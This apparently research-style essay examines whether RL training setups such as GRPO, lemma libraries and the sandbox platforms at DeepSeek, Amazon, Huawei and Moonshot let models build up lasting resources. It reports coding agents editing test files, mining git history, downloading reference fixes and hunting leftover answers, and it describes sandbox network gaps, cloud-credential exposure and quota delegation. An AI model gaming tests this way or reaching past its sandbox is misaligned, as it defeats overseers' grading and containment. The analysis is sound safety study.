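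*DARTS* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up training, reports that a larger length penalty lowered performance on downstream tasks by 2 to 7%. The method instead samples up to twice as many attempts as it needs and trains on the shortest ones plus the single longest, so a long correct answer can still receive a large advantage.

DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V4* to reason in three modes: Non-think for quick answers, Think High for slower analysis, and Think Max for the hardest problems. The modes were trained with different length penalties and context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). For Think Max, DeepSeek also adds an instruction to use the "absolute maximum" of effort "with no shortcuts permitted". DeepSeek's description of this training gives no figures for the penalties, so outsiders can't calculate how much each extra token lowered the reward in each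 mode. The final model has to reason at different lengths depending on the response format and instruction, so its training didn't favour a single amount of reasoning.

### Running contest programs

Grading contest programs requires running huge numbers of short, untrusted programs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's platform for running model-written code. The platform includes FnCall, a service intended for short, stateless jobs such as online-judge tasks, where a system compiles and tests a program.

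A caller sends FnCall the code, any files it depends on and the type of task. FnCall runs the job in an existing container to save the time of creating a new one. It then cleans up the task's state on a "best-effort" basis and reuses the container. Callers of this "stateless" service therefore shouldn't rely on anything persisting, although some state may remain after cleanup. Huang and colleagues measured sandbox lifetimes only for other parts of the platform, so it is unclear how long a FnCall container stays in service.

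If the cleanup missed a temporary file, a later program could in principle read it. In a single-answer episode, the model cannot inspect the container before its answer is graded, so it would have to write code that looked for a file that might not be there.

An attempt that left the file would receive no reward from a later group's success, and the same is true of anything else that survives a reset. If the file helped another attempt in the same group, it would reduce the advantage of the attempt that left it. For example, if only one of eight attempts passes, its advantage under GRPO is +2.65. If a file it leaves behind lets a second attempt pass, the first attempt's advantage drops to +1.73.

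### Is longer reasoning a way of gathering resources?

Tokens are the main resource in these episodes, so longer reasoning is the most obvious form that resource acquisition could take. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training as the model learned to check its work, reconsider steps and try other methods. DeepSeek did not ask for this and attributes it to the model adapting to the reward. When DeepSeek doubled the token limit at step 8,200, response length and performance both jumped.

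This growth shows a model using more of its token budget, rather than building up a stock that one action adds to and a later action can draw on. Nothing R1-Zero does within an episode changes its limit of 32,768 tokens, and if it solves a problem in 2,000, it can't save the other 30,768 for the next one.

DeepSeek eventually raised the limit on response length. If it did so because responses were getting long, the model's behaviour influenced its later budget. But the new limit applied equally to every later attempt, and no earlier attempt got credit for it. Rewarding a model for causing the increase would require an outer selection process like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, which compared learners after the benefits had arrived.

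Within an episode, a model can reuse intermediate results from its own reasoning. It might use 500 tokens to derive a formula and then apply it in three places. The final grade credits the tokens that derived the formula, so the formula meets the condition for an asset, but it is lost with the context when the episode ends. A length curve can't show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's responses came from deriving reusable results, because checking an answer at the end also uses tokens but produces nothing for later steps.

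Some growth in response length may not be useful. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before it averages across responses, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the correction it would get in one of 1,000. *DAPO* found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which this averaging failed to discourage. When every token was given equal weight instead, response length grew in a healthier way.

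Training can also make reasoning shorter. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) is ByteDance's model for writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The model can search a library of known theorems, run Python and test parts of a proof. Each attempt is limited to about 64,000 tokens and 28 tool calls. The reward was 1 for a valid proof and −1 otherwise, with no penalty for length. During training, the average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000 and from about 15 tool calls to 10, while accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

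ByteDance thinks that Seed-Prover 1.5 had partly internalized what it used to look up with its search tool. If so, it needed less of its budget because some of that knowledge was now in its weights. R1-Zero and Seed-Prover 1.5 both got their main reward for correct results, but R1-Zero used more tokens as it improved and Seed-Prover 1.5 used fewer. The comparison is loose because the models started from very different points and Seed-Prover 1.5 had tools. Still, it suggests that models learn how much reasoning their problems need, and it counts against a general drive to use as much as possible.

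### Theorem provers that keep lemmas

In mathematics, the closest thing to a lasting resource is a store of lemmas, the intermediate results used to prove larger theorems. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, a prover can reuse it without proving it again. This may give a model an incentive to collect lemmas, depending on whether the store is available during training or only afterward.

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that kept one library of lemmas across many problems. The system added every lemma that passed the checker and retrieved relevant ones for later proofs. It prompted existing language models without changing their weights, so no model could learn to build the library.

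LEGO-Prover's library doesn't seem to have helped much. According to *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), the system collected over 20,000 lemmas, but exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. Giving each problem its own library made little difference to performance. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that had no library. Using GPT-4o on a fifth of a standard test set, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of the problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computation, and with equal computation its score fell to 23.8%.

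A more carefully managed library can work much better. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) alternates between proving practice problems and reorganizing the resulting lemmas. It turns clusters of similar lemmas into more general ones and drops those it rarely uses, keeping fewer than 100. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it proved 104 of 154 inequality problems, compared with 55 without a library. It used 35 of its 41 inequality lemmas on unseen problems.

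These lemmas carry over from one problem to the next, and the useful ones are kept. But Zhang and colleagues used off-the-shelf language models without training them further, so frequent use of a lemma does not make the model that wrote it more likely to write similar ones.

ByteDance's original prover came closer to combining a store with training. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a pool of lemmas for each difficult problem, which many attempts at that problem share but which does not carry over to other problems. In the most intensive setting, the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it may have several thousand proved facts, and it gives the model a few hundred of the most promising.

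This accumulation happens when people use the trained model. In training, ByteDance randomly added proved lemmas, failed attempts and summaries of earlier attempts to the prompts, which taught the model to use results from outside the current attempt. The reward was 1 for proving the statement in the prompt and 0 otherwise, so an attempt that proved a valuable lemma but not the theorem would score 0, even if the lemma later made another attempt succeed. A formatting penalty encouraged the model to write lemmas before the main proof, whether or not anything later used them.

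Seed-Prover 1.5 keeps proved lemmas until the end of the episode, but not beyond it. When Lean accepts a lemma, the system stores it in the running context so the model can use it in later steps without proving it again.

ByteDance also trained a separate model to outline proofs, and it did reward this model for work meant for later use. The model breaks a theorem into lemmas that the prover will try to prove afterwards. An outline earns 1 if it has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check of its structure and gets a high enough score from a language-model judge, and −1 otherwise. The judge considers, among other things, whether the lemmas make the problem easier, so the grade includes a forecast of the outline's usefulness to the prover, much like the supervisor's scores in Carlsmith's example of the profit-maximizing AI.

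Rewards can also go to individual steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback to assign credit to tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof, and reports better results in most tests than using final grades alone. This method could reward a sound step in a failed proof, unlike the original Seed-Prover's reward. It still assigns credit within a single attempt, regardless of whether the step would be useful in another.

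Google DeepMind's AlphaProof retains what it learns about a hard problem in its weights. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof starts from a generally trained model and trains it further with reinforcement learning on the problem and variants of it. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains a model to shorten proofs, also tests further training on the problems it is trying to solve. The starting proofs stay fixed throughout, so any improvement has to come from the model's parameters. With both methods, later attempts can benefit from earlier ones without being given their lemmas.

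## Repository tasks in disposable containers, 2025–2026

A model fixing a bug in a repository has a working computer, where it can install packages, start programs and write its own tools, whereas a model working on a mathematics problem can produce little except text. In the published systems for training on repository tasks, none of these packages, programs or tools outlast the attempt, and some stop mattering slightly earlier, when grading begins.

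### One attempt at Amazon

Yan and colleagues describe Amazon's Sandman service in enough detail to follow the attempt outlined earlier from request to reward. The production tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real, human-reviewed issues from 12 Python projects.

A worker process outside the sandbox receives the task and requests the sandbox. Sandman starts it from the task's image, normally with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, and mounts a small server program into it. That program runs commands and reads and writes files for the agent. It keeps a single shell open throughout, so variables and background processes persist between commands.

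The model runs elsewhere, on GPUs. It writes a command, the worker passes the command to the sandbox, and the output returns to the model as text. In sampled traces from two of Amazon's four training campaigns, sandboxes were idle for 74–91% of their lifetimes while waiting for the model's next command.

When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, leaving out test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Sandman then creates the second sandbox, where the grader restores the official tests, applies the patch and runs the tests, with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

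Some images contain edits of their own, which can end up in the patch and prevent it from applying. In that case the grader reverts the image's edits and tries again, as it did in 165 of 640 gradings during a short validation run. A patch scores zero if it still doesn't apply or if it fails the tests. If the infrastructure fails, the trainer retries, and if there is still no verdict, it samples a new attempt.

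GRPO compares the rewards from eight attempts at each task. The trainer used in the four campaigns released the agent's sandbox before grading began, while the current trainer keeps it until grading finishes. In both versions, only the patch is carried from the agent's sandbox to the grading sandbox. Sandman can reuse grading sandboxes after checking their state, but by default it creates a new one for each test suite.

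Amazon now also checks before training that a task's tests accept a known good patch and reject an empty one. Two tasks from the Django web framework failed this check because their official tests accepted an empty patch. Training on such a task can reward an attempt that fixed nothing, along with every script the agent wrote during it.

### What gets through in the patch

Suppose the agent installs a package to run part of the repository's test suite, the tests reveal the bug, and the agent fixes it. The second sandbox lacks the package, which matters only if the fix imports it. In that case, the import fails and the attempt scores zero. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards using such packages to investigate bugs, but away from relying on them in its fixes.

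The same goes for a background server that the agent starts to test its changes, or a script it keeps in a temporary directory. Neither reaches the grader, so each can raise the reward only by helping the agent write a better patch. Under the earlier condition for an asset, the benefit of each use is how much it raises the patch's chance of passing.

A patch can include files the agent adds to the repository, so if the new code calls a helper module that the agent wrote there, the module will be available when the tests run. Yan and colleagues also saw patches that installed stub packages (minimal stand-ins for real ones) and found that the grade could depend on which user account ran the tests.

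The patch can also include a new regression test, but the official tests determine the grade, so writing one improves the grade only if it helps the agent get the fix right.

Testing in the first sandbox also helps only to the extent that its results match those in the second. The two share an image, but other settings can affect the results. When Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches under different conditions, 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them because outgoing network traffic was blocked. If an agent had network access and its grader did not, tests would sometimes pass for the agent and then fail in grading.

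### Grading the machine instead

In terminal tasks, the agent must produce a result on the machine, such as a processed data file or a repaired log system, and the grader inspects the machine as the agent left it. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), another Amazon project, presents an open recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model. The recipe includes a stage for terminal and software tasks. When the agent stops, the system copies the tests into the agent's sandbox and runs them there. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, and the system then destroys the sandbox.

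In this arrangement, an installed package or a running process can be part of the answer. For example, an agent asked to get a service working has to leave it running. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the machine in good order, but only until the tests finish.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that connects existing coding agents to reinforcement learning. It grades a repository in the sandbox where the agent worked, rather than using a patch and a second sandbox. After the agent finishes, a script resets the test files, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Any package the agent installed would still be there, so a fix that imports it could pass at Huawei and fail at Amazon, even if the issue, the repository and the agent's actions were the same.

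Working in the sandbox that the grader will use also gives the agent more to interfere with. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found agents editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, and reading the repository's git history, which can contain the real fix, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. A further 1.9% downloaded the reference fix. A copied answer is an excellent asset by the definition used here, because it takes only a few tokens and almost guarantees a pass. The system now hides the history while the agent works, withholds the tests until grading, reverts edits to test files and restricts network access.

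The reward formula affects small investments as well. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. They work at Surge AI, a company whose experts wrote the tasks. Their reward gives partial credit:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\left[\text{every } P_i = 1\right]\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j$$

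Here $P_i$ is the result of the $i$-th test of existing behaviour, and $F_j$ the result of the $j$-th of $N$ checks on what the task asked for. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25 if it breaks no existing tests, but one that satisfies all 12 scores 0 if it breaks even one. Terminal tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward is the fraction of checks satisfied.

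Partial credit also gives the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. Mehta and colleagues calculate that under pass-or-fail grading, 43% of groups of eight give no signal if each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, and 66% if it has a 5% chance. Suppose two of eight attempts write a small test program and satisfy 9 of 12 checks, while the other six satisfy 6. Partial credit gives the two an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58, even though none of the eight passes. Training can therefore reinforce writing a helpful tool on tasks the model never fully solves.

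The requirement that old tests still pass discourages careless changes to shared components. An agent that replaces one to make its own work easier loses everything it gained if the change breaks a single old test. Mehta and colleagues used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that scores groups the same way but adjusts the model by whole responses rather than by single tokens.

### Limits in six systems

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a lightweight alternative to containers, built mainly for researchers without access to large clusters. It gives each attempt a private directory and uses Linux kernel features to hide the rest of the machine. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a commercial coding model. Kuaishou trained separate experts for software engineering, terminal work and other areas, then combined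 them through on-policy distillation.

In the table, a dash means no figure, which need not mean no limit.

| System | Tokens | Turns | Clock time | Tools | Network | Grading | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman (Yan and colleagues) | 16,384 after the prompt; 32,768 in two runs | Undisclosed | Agent: undisclosed. Tests: 1,800 s | Shell commands, file reading and editing | Outgoing traffic blocked by default; not blocked in two early campaigns | Patch, tested in a second sandbox | Deletes both sandboxes |
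| LEGO-RL (Du and colleagues) | 30,000 for the prompt, 170,000 for the response | Training: undisclosed. Evaluation: 200 | 3,000 s each for agent and tests in a published example | Those of OpenHands SDK, Claude Code or OpenCode | Firewall with separate rules for each phase | Hidden tests in the same sandbox | New sandbox for every attempt |
| Cross-Benchmark Transfer (Mehta and colleagues) | 65,536 per turn, 262,144 per attempt | – | – | Bash only | Apparently no open internet | Hidden checks on the final state, with partial credit | Isolated sandbox for each attempt |
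| Rufus-Air, coding stage (Chang and colleagues) | – | Typically tens to hundreds of tool calls | – | One tool, which runs a shell command | – | Tests on the final state in the same sandbox | Destroys the virtual machine |
| SWE-MiniSandbox (Yuan and colleagues) | – | – | 300 s of agent interaction; 60 s per command | A terminal session, through SWE-agent | – | Test-based rules | New private directory for each attempt |
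| KAT-Coder-V2 (*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*) | – | Capped, no figure | Capped, no figure | Those of several coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenCode | – | Test suites for software tasks | One container for each attempt |

The entry for Surge AI's network access is inferred from Mehta and colleagues, who list one benchmark's open internet access among its differences from their training. A seventh system, Agent Lightning, collects training data by hooking into the code of existing agents. Du and colleagues found no sandbox execution reported for it when they compared training frameworks, so the limits presumably depend on the agent and environment its users connect.

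The token limits differ by more than a factor of ten, even though two of the systems train the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With OpenHands, one of the three coding agents that Du and colleagues used, an average attempt early in training took about 47 turns and 43,500 tokens, more than two and a half times Sandman's usual limit of 16,384. At the same rate of roughly 930 tokens per turn, 16,384 tokens would allow about 18 turns and 170,000 would allow about 182. This comparison is rough, because the tasks and agents differ and the two limits may not count the same tokens. Still, five turns spent on a helper script would use a far larger share of the smaller limit.

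Time limits also vary. Yuan and colleagues report that agents interacted for 228 to 277 seconds on average, against a limit of 300. An agent that spent a minute on setup would use a fifth of its time. A longer build would also exceed the 60-second command limit unless the agent ran it in the background. At Huawei, agents using OpenHands had a median running time of 708 seconds, and about 1% of attempts took more than 2,801 seconds. If the usual limit was 3,000 seconds, most attempts had ample time left for a slow build.

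How a trainer treats attempts that reach a limit matters as much as the limit itself. Du and colleagues keep the grade when an attempt reaches its turn or token limit. Because a clock timeout may be an infrastructure failure, they remove timed-out attempts from both the group comparison and the update.

In the earlier example of a task with ten bugs, two of eight attempts write a helper script and finish, while the other six run out of turns or time. If the six hit the turn limit and fail the tests, the two with the script each get an advantage of +1.73. If the six hit the clock limit, the trainer drops them. The remaining two both passed, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the script. This system can therefore reward a tool that saves turns, but might not reward one that saves only seconds.

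Surge AI's trainer excludes attempts cut short by a length limit from the update, but Mehta and colleagues don't specify whether those attempts' rewards still count in the group's average. If they do, an attempt that finished because of its script would gain from the comparison, but training wouldn't discourage the attempts that were cut short. Chang and colleagues remove attempts before calculating advantages if the sandbox failed to start or the verifier timed out. All three exclusions make sense as ways to keep noise out of training, but they can also hide the disadvantage of running slowly.

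The systems also train models of very different sizes. Yuan and colleagues used research models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which solved between 8.6% and 16.8% of SWE-bench Verified after reinforcement learning. The model in Sandman and LEGO-RL has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, and reached 70.4% in its best LEGO-RL run. Rufus-Air has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active.

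KAT-Coder-V2 and Kimi K2.7 Code are closer to the models that companies sell for serious work. KAT-Coder-V2 solved 79.6% of SWE-bench Verified, about one percentage point less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. However, Surge AI ran the Kimi training itself and updated only a small set of added weights, so its limits may differ from Moonshot's. None of the six accounts comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose limits could be much looser, especially for tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

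### Fewer things to acquire

In a "bash only" environment, the designers fix the list of functions that the model can call directly, but the agent can still use the shell to run any program it writes. For example, it can write its own search program and use it repeatedly. It can't use a browser or consult a second model if the sandbox provides no access to one.

Some environments are much more restrictive. In an earlier stage of Rufus-Air's training, the model works with a simulated service, such as a music-streaming application, through about 35 functions that read and change a database, including one that creates a playlist. The model can collect information and rearrange the data, but it cannot save a script.

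A better set of tools would help a model solve more tasks. Before any training at Huawei, the same model solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands and 57.2% with OpenCode. That gap of 6.8 percentage points is about as large as the gains from reinforcement learning, which ranged from 5.8 to 9.4 points across three coding agents. Some of the gap may come from differences in the agents' prompts and context management rather than their tools. The researchers choose the coding agent before the attempt begins, and the model cannot switch to a better one during the attempt.

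Sandman's current default for software tasks blocks all outgoing network traffic except replies and traffic within the sandbox, so the agent can't download packages, copy a published fix or rent computing power. It also can't preserve a file across resets by uploading it during one attempt and downloading it in the next.

These rules are sometimes missing. In two of Amazon's four campaigns, covering 48 of 122 runs, the sandboxes had no such block. They could also obtain tokens from the cloud provider's metadata service, which machines commonly use to get credentials for other cloud services. Yan and colleagues chose not to test whether the sandboxes could get usable credentials. In a separate check, they found six sandboxes labeled as having outgoing traffic blocked. All six reached the internet, because the version of Sandman that created them had never installed the block. Sandman now applies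 the label only if it has also installed the rules.

At Huawei, a separate process controls the firewall with privileges the agent lacks, so administrator rights inside the sandbox would not be enough to change the rules. Du and colleagues also put everything the tests need into the image, so the grader can run without a network.

Agents also can't easily get more computing power. Sandman fixes the processor and memory allowance when it creates a sandbox, and leaves out the credential that programs normally use to make requests to the cluster. Agents seem to have had little use for more, since in a sample of 198 sandboxes, average processor use was 10.5% of what the jobs had requested and average memory use was 1.9%. The scarce resource in these attempts is the model's tokens, and the agent's commands can't raise that limit because the model runs outside the sandbox.

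Finally, each sandbox holds one task. This rules out a lot of potential reuse, because the model attempts the same task many times. In its first campaign, Amazon trained on 24 tasks and created about 80,000 agent sandboxes across 32 runs, or roughly 100 per task in each run. A dependency that took ten minutes to build in one attempt could in principle have saved time in the other 99, but the reset deletes it. Each attempt that needs it has to build it again, and only the model's weights carry anything over between attempts.

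SWE-MiniSandbox gives each attempt a private directory, but to save space it mounts the same Miniconda Python installation into every sandbox. Unless that installation is read-only, an agent's changes to it could outlast the attempt and affect others.

### What an agent can still build

An agent can still use early turns for work that helps it later in the same attempt. For example, it can write a reproduction script, a short program that triggers the bug, and run it after each edit to see whether the bug is gone. The script doesn't have to be in the patch to be useful, because it helps keep the agent from submitting a fix that doesn't work.

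A compiled dependency can play a similar role. Suppose part of a repository takes four minutes to build, and no test will run without it. Once built, it stays on disk for as long as the sandbox exists, so every later test can use it. The build is probably worth the time under a 3,000-second limit, but SWE-MiniSandbox's 300-second limit would leave one minute for everything else.

To see whether training encouraged this kind of preparation, Du and colleagues compared 420 attempts from the beginning of their OpenHands run with 420 from the end. They used fixed rules to count behaviours in the transcripts:

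| Behaviour | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Files examined before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |

An agent also has to read a file only once and can then use the text for as long as it stays in context. By the end of training, the model read about twice as many files before changing anything. It still rarely reproduced the bug first, a practice most programming courses recommend. It did so in about 47 of the 420 attempts, a modest increase from 28.

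These changes are consistent with the idea that training rewards preparation when it improves the final grade, but they don't prove it, because this was a single run and any of the habits could have grown alongside whatever was raising the score. The reward was pass or fail with no penalty for length, so extra reading wasn't penalized unless it pushed an attempt over a limit. Average turns per attempt rose from about 47 to 83, and not all of the additional turns were useful. On the validation tasks, the share of attempts in which the model used up its budget repeating itself rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

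Mehta and colleagues found more ambitious examples when they compared Kimi K2.7 Code before and after their training. These come from benchmark tests of the trained model, not from training attempts. For a task about designing console hardware, the model wrote a software emulator in Python and compared it with its hardware design instruction by instruction. Another task asked for a program to decompress Zstandard files on a machine with no Zstandard software. The model first wrote a compressor so that it could make test files and check that decompressing them restored the original data.

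The researchers' explanation is that the graders are hidden and the training tasks have no reference solution. An agent can therefore check its work only by producing its own evidence, and attempts that do so tend to score higher. When that happens in training, the tool meets the asset condition within a single attempt. The examples can't show how often it happens, because the researchers mostly read tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had passed.

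The preparation doesn't seem to have made attempts longer overall. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing repositories, the median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 after training, even though the described reward didn't penalize length. Attempts got longer in Huawei's study, which also had no length penalty. The two studies used different models, tasks and coding agents, any of which could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that an early check can save a long search later, so an agent that prepares more may finish sooner.

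## Sandbox platforms in production, 2026

A helper script or compiled dependency is normally useful only while its sandbox exists. Published accounts of the platforms at DeepSeek, Amazon and Moonshot give some idea of how long sandboxes last, and describe a few ways state can survive an interruption or even the end of the sandbox.

### How long a sandbox lives

DeepSeek has used its DSec platform for all its sandboxed reinforcement learning and evaluation from DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4.1. Huang and colleagues report that one unit of the platform, with nearly 160 machines, serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has run about 380,000 at once. DeepSeek operates several such units, and a single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

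Most of these sandboxes are containers, which share an operating-system kernel with other containers on the same machine, or microVMs, small virtual machines that each run their own kernel. In samples of 30,000 containers and 10,000 microVMs from one week in early 2026, the median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs. At least 1% of each lasted more than three hours.

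An agent's changes persist throughout this time. DSec builds each sandbox from read-only layers, which hold the operating system, the task's repository and tools such as the coding agent, with a writable layer on top. If the agent edits a source file, the writable layer stores the altered copy, which hides the original but leaves it unchanged. Many sandboxes can therefore share the same read-only layers, and a new one starts from the original files whatever earlier agents did. The platform frees a sandbox's local resources when the caller stops it or a time limit expires. Huang and colleagues give a sample request that sets this limit at 300 seconds without activity.

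### Lifetime and horizon

If DeepSeek's sandboxes wait for the model as much as Amazon's did (74–91% of their lifetimes), a container with the median lifetime of 17 minutes is busy for only about 1.5 to 4.5 minutes. The waiting share may be even higher at Moonshot. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's summary of Moonshot's technical report, reports that inference can account for about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime, which would leave about 20 seconds out of 17 minutes.

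Sandbox lifetimes therefore depend heavily on how fast the model generates text. If DeepSeek doubled its inference speed, its sandboxes would finish much sooner, but agents could take the same number of turns and get just as much use out of a helper script. A limit on turns or tokens is a better guide than sandbox lifetime to whether an agent can go on to benefit from work such as writing that script.

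A sandbox can also exist before the agent's first turn and after its last. Huang and colleagues show a typical run that begins with a setup phase and ends with tests. In one validation run by Yan and colleagues, Amazon's pool launched sandboxes for grading in advance, and 450 of its 891 sandboxes went unused.

DeepSeek's sample mixes training with evaluation, and Huang and colleagues give no separate figures. Evaluation produces a score but no weight update, so the model isn't rewarded for writing a script that helps an agent through a three-hour evaluation, and such a script isn't an asset in the sense used here. Evaluation could be a large part of the total, because the median container image was used for only three sandboxes within a single job, while DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each problem when it trained R1-Zero. But the company may use smaller groups for software tasks, or build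 separate images for reasons that Huang and colleagues don't discuss.

The number of sandboxes does not equal the number of episodes, so three million sandboxes a day could mean far fewer than three million attempts. Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, and about 60% of them were for grading. Since V4.1, DeepSeek has used a second container to manage each agent's sandbox.

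### Pausing an attempt

Long attempts have to survive interruptions. DeepSeek routinely moves GPUs from one job to another, which stops the model while its agents are in the middle of tasks. The sandboxes run on separate machines, so the agents' files can remain intact.

Before V4.1, the program that passed text between the model and the sandbox ran inside the GPU job and stopped when the job did. To resume an attempt, DeepSeek used a log of the agent's commands. When the restored attempt reached a command that the sandbox had already run, the system returned the recorded result instead of running it again. Rerunning a command that added a line to a file, for example, would have added the line twice.

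DeepSeek has since moved that program out of the GPU job. The agent's sandbox and the container that manages it hold the complete state of the attempt, and a restarted job reconnects to them. While the job is suspended, DSec frees memory by freezing a container's processes and moving their memory to swap, or by saving a snapshot of a microVM and shutting it down. Either kind resumes automatically at the next command.

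Moonshot also pauses attempts that are running normally. Its platform, AgentENV, ran the microVMs behind Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Attempts at that scale vary widely in length, and waiting for the slowest would leave expensive hardware idle. According to codepointer, Moonshot stops generating text once a set fraction of the attempts have finished, and resumes the others in the next training iteration. Saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory.

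*Kimi K3* (2026) mentions "persistent rollout and sandbox states" in its abstract. According to codepointer, this means that an unfinished attempt is saved, although the phrase could be read as describing a workspace that an agent keeps from one task to the next. The model's weights may change while the attempt is paused, so a newer version of the model may finish work that an older one began.

When a paused sandbox resumes, the same agent continues its work, and the grade covers what it did both before and after the interruption. Suppose an agent spends four minutes on a build that it will need for ten test runs, and the GPU job stops after three runs. Pausing keeps the build available for the other seven, whereas the agent would lose it if the sandbox disappeared. In the earlier inequality, pausing raises the probability $p_j$ that each later use happens before the credited span ends. It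 therefore strengthens the incentive to prepare for later work in the same episode, but doesn't create an incentive to prepare for the next episode.

A pause can delay the grade until after one or more weight updates, but the grade still covers only that attempt. GRPO gives the tokens from before the pause the same advantage as those after it. Moonshot's exact treatment may differ. According to codepointer, Moonshot uses a per-token regularization term to deal with the mismatch between old and new weights, which suggests it still trains on the earlier tokens.

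### Copies and snapshots

AgentENV can also fork a running sandbox, which means starting copies from its current state. Moonshot runs grading tests in a disposable fork, so files or processes the tests create can't affect the original. The fork keeps installed packages and other changes to the machine, whereas Amazon carries only a patch into a new sandbox. A fix that relies on a package the agent installed could therefore pass, as it could at Huawei.

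A trainer could use the same feature to start several attempts from one half-finished workspace. For example, an agent might spend 20 turns building a test program, and eight copies would then continue separately from that point. Whether training rewarded the first 20 turns would depend on how the trainer combined the eight grades. If those turns received the average grade, training would reward building something useful to all eight copies. Codepointer mentions forks only for grading, and snapshots for recovery when an environment fails, so it is unclear whether Moonshot trains this way.

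DeepSeek's DSec can carry an agent's work into later episodes. Researchers can't prepare hundreds of thousands of environments by hand, so they have agents do it. A builder agent works in an ordinary sandbox, where it might install dependencies and get a repository's tests to run. It can then save its disk changes as a snapshot, from which DSec can create new sandboxes. An internal system checks the quality of the environments and exports them for training and evaluation.

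A package that a builder agent installed could carry over to the start of thousands of later attempts, long after the builder's session ended. Huang and colleagues counted 4,889 microVM snapshots in use during one week, but they don't specify how many came from builder agents.

However, the builder doesn't appear to receive the later agents' grades. Huang and colleagues describe giving builders instructions and checking what they produce, but not training them on how well other agents perform in the resulting environments. A laboratory that wanted to train builders could easily do so by rewarding each one according to the pass rate in its environments. The credited span would then run from the builder's session to the end of the later agents' attempts, and training would reward the builder for leaving behind something useful.

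DeepSeek also tries to limit what builders leave behind. Builders and later agents use separate accounts, and packing removes leftover data from the writable layer so that reference answers don't end up in the new environment. The precaution is sensible because agents on DSec have searched for leftover answers.

### Quotas that agents can pass on

The DSec platform has a formal way for agents to manage computing power, the resource that people worried about power-seeking AI mention most often. Each project has a quota that limits how much computing power it can use. An authorized agent can create a subproject, give it part of the quota and grant others permission to manage it. Humans and agents use the same interface and follow the same rules.

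Under this arrangement, an agent can divide its allowance but not increase it. If its project may run 100 sandboxes, the agent could let a helper use 20 of them but not 120, and it couldn't grant the helper a permission it didn't have itself. Agents have much less freedom at Amazon, where the sandbox has a fixed size and no credentials for the cluster.

If an agent under training gives some of its quota to a helper whose work improves the final result, the grade can reward that decision. A subproject is a record in DSec's management system rather than a file in a sandbox, so deleting the sandbox wouldn't necessarily remove it. Huang and colleagues don't say when subprojects expire or whether a later attempt could gain access to one, so it's unclear whether a subproject could become a lasting resource. They also don't specify whether models ever have these permissions during training episodes,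 as opposed to when they build environments or run other agents.

Even if a subproject outlived its episode, GRPO would not train a model to set one up in advance, because only the attempt that used the subproject would get credit. To train a model to accumulate quota, a laboratory would have to make the episode long enough to include the quota's later use, or keep the agents that held the most quota at the end.

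### Why a clean repository isn't a clean machine

Amazon has tested letting several attempts use the same machine one after another, a form of persistence that most training systems avoid. Only the sandboxes that run the tests are reused this way, never those in which agents work. Yan and colleagues didn't reuse sandboxes this way in their four production campaigns.

Restoring the repository with Git does not fully reset a used sandbox. The commands `git reset` and `git clean` can restore tracked files and remove new ones, but only inside the repository. If one patch's tests upgrade a library in the system's Python installation, change a settings file in the home directory and leave a server running, all three changes remain after the cleanup, even though the source code looks untouched. The next patch will import the upgraded library, and its tests may fail because the old server occupies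 the network port they need.

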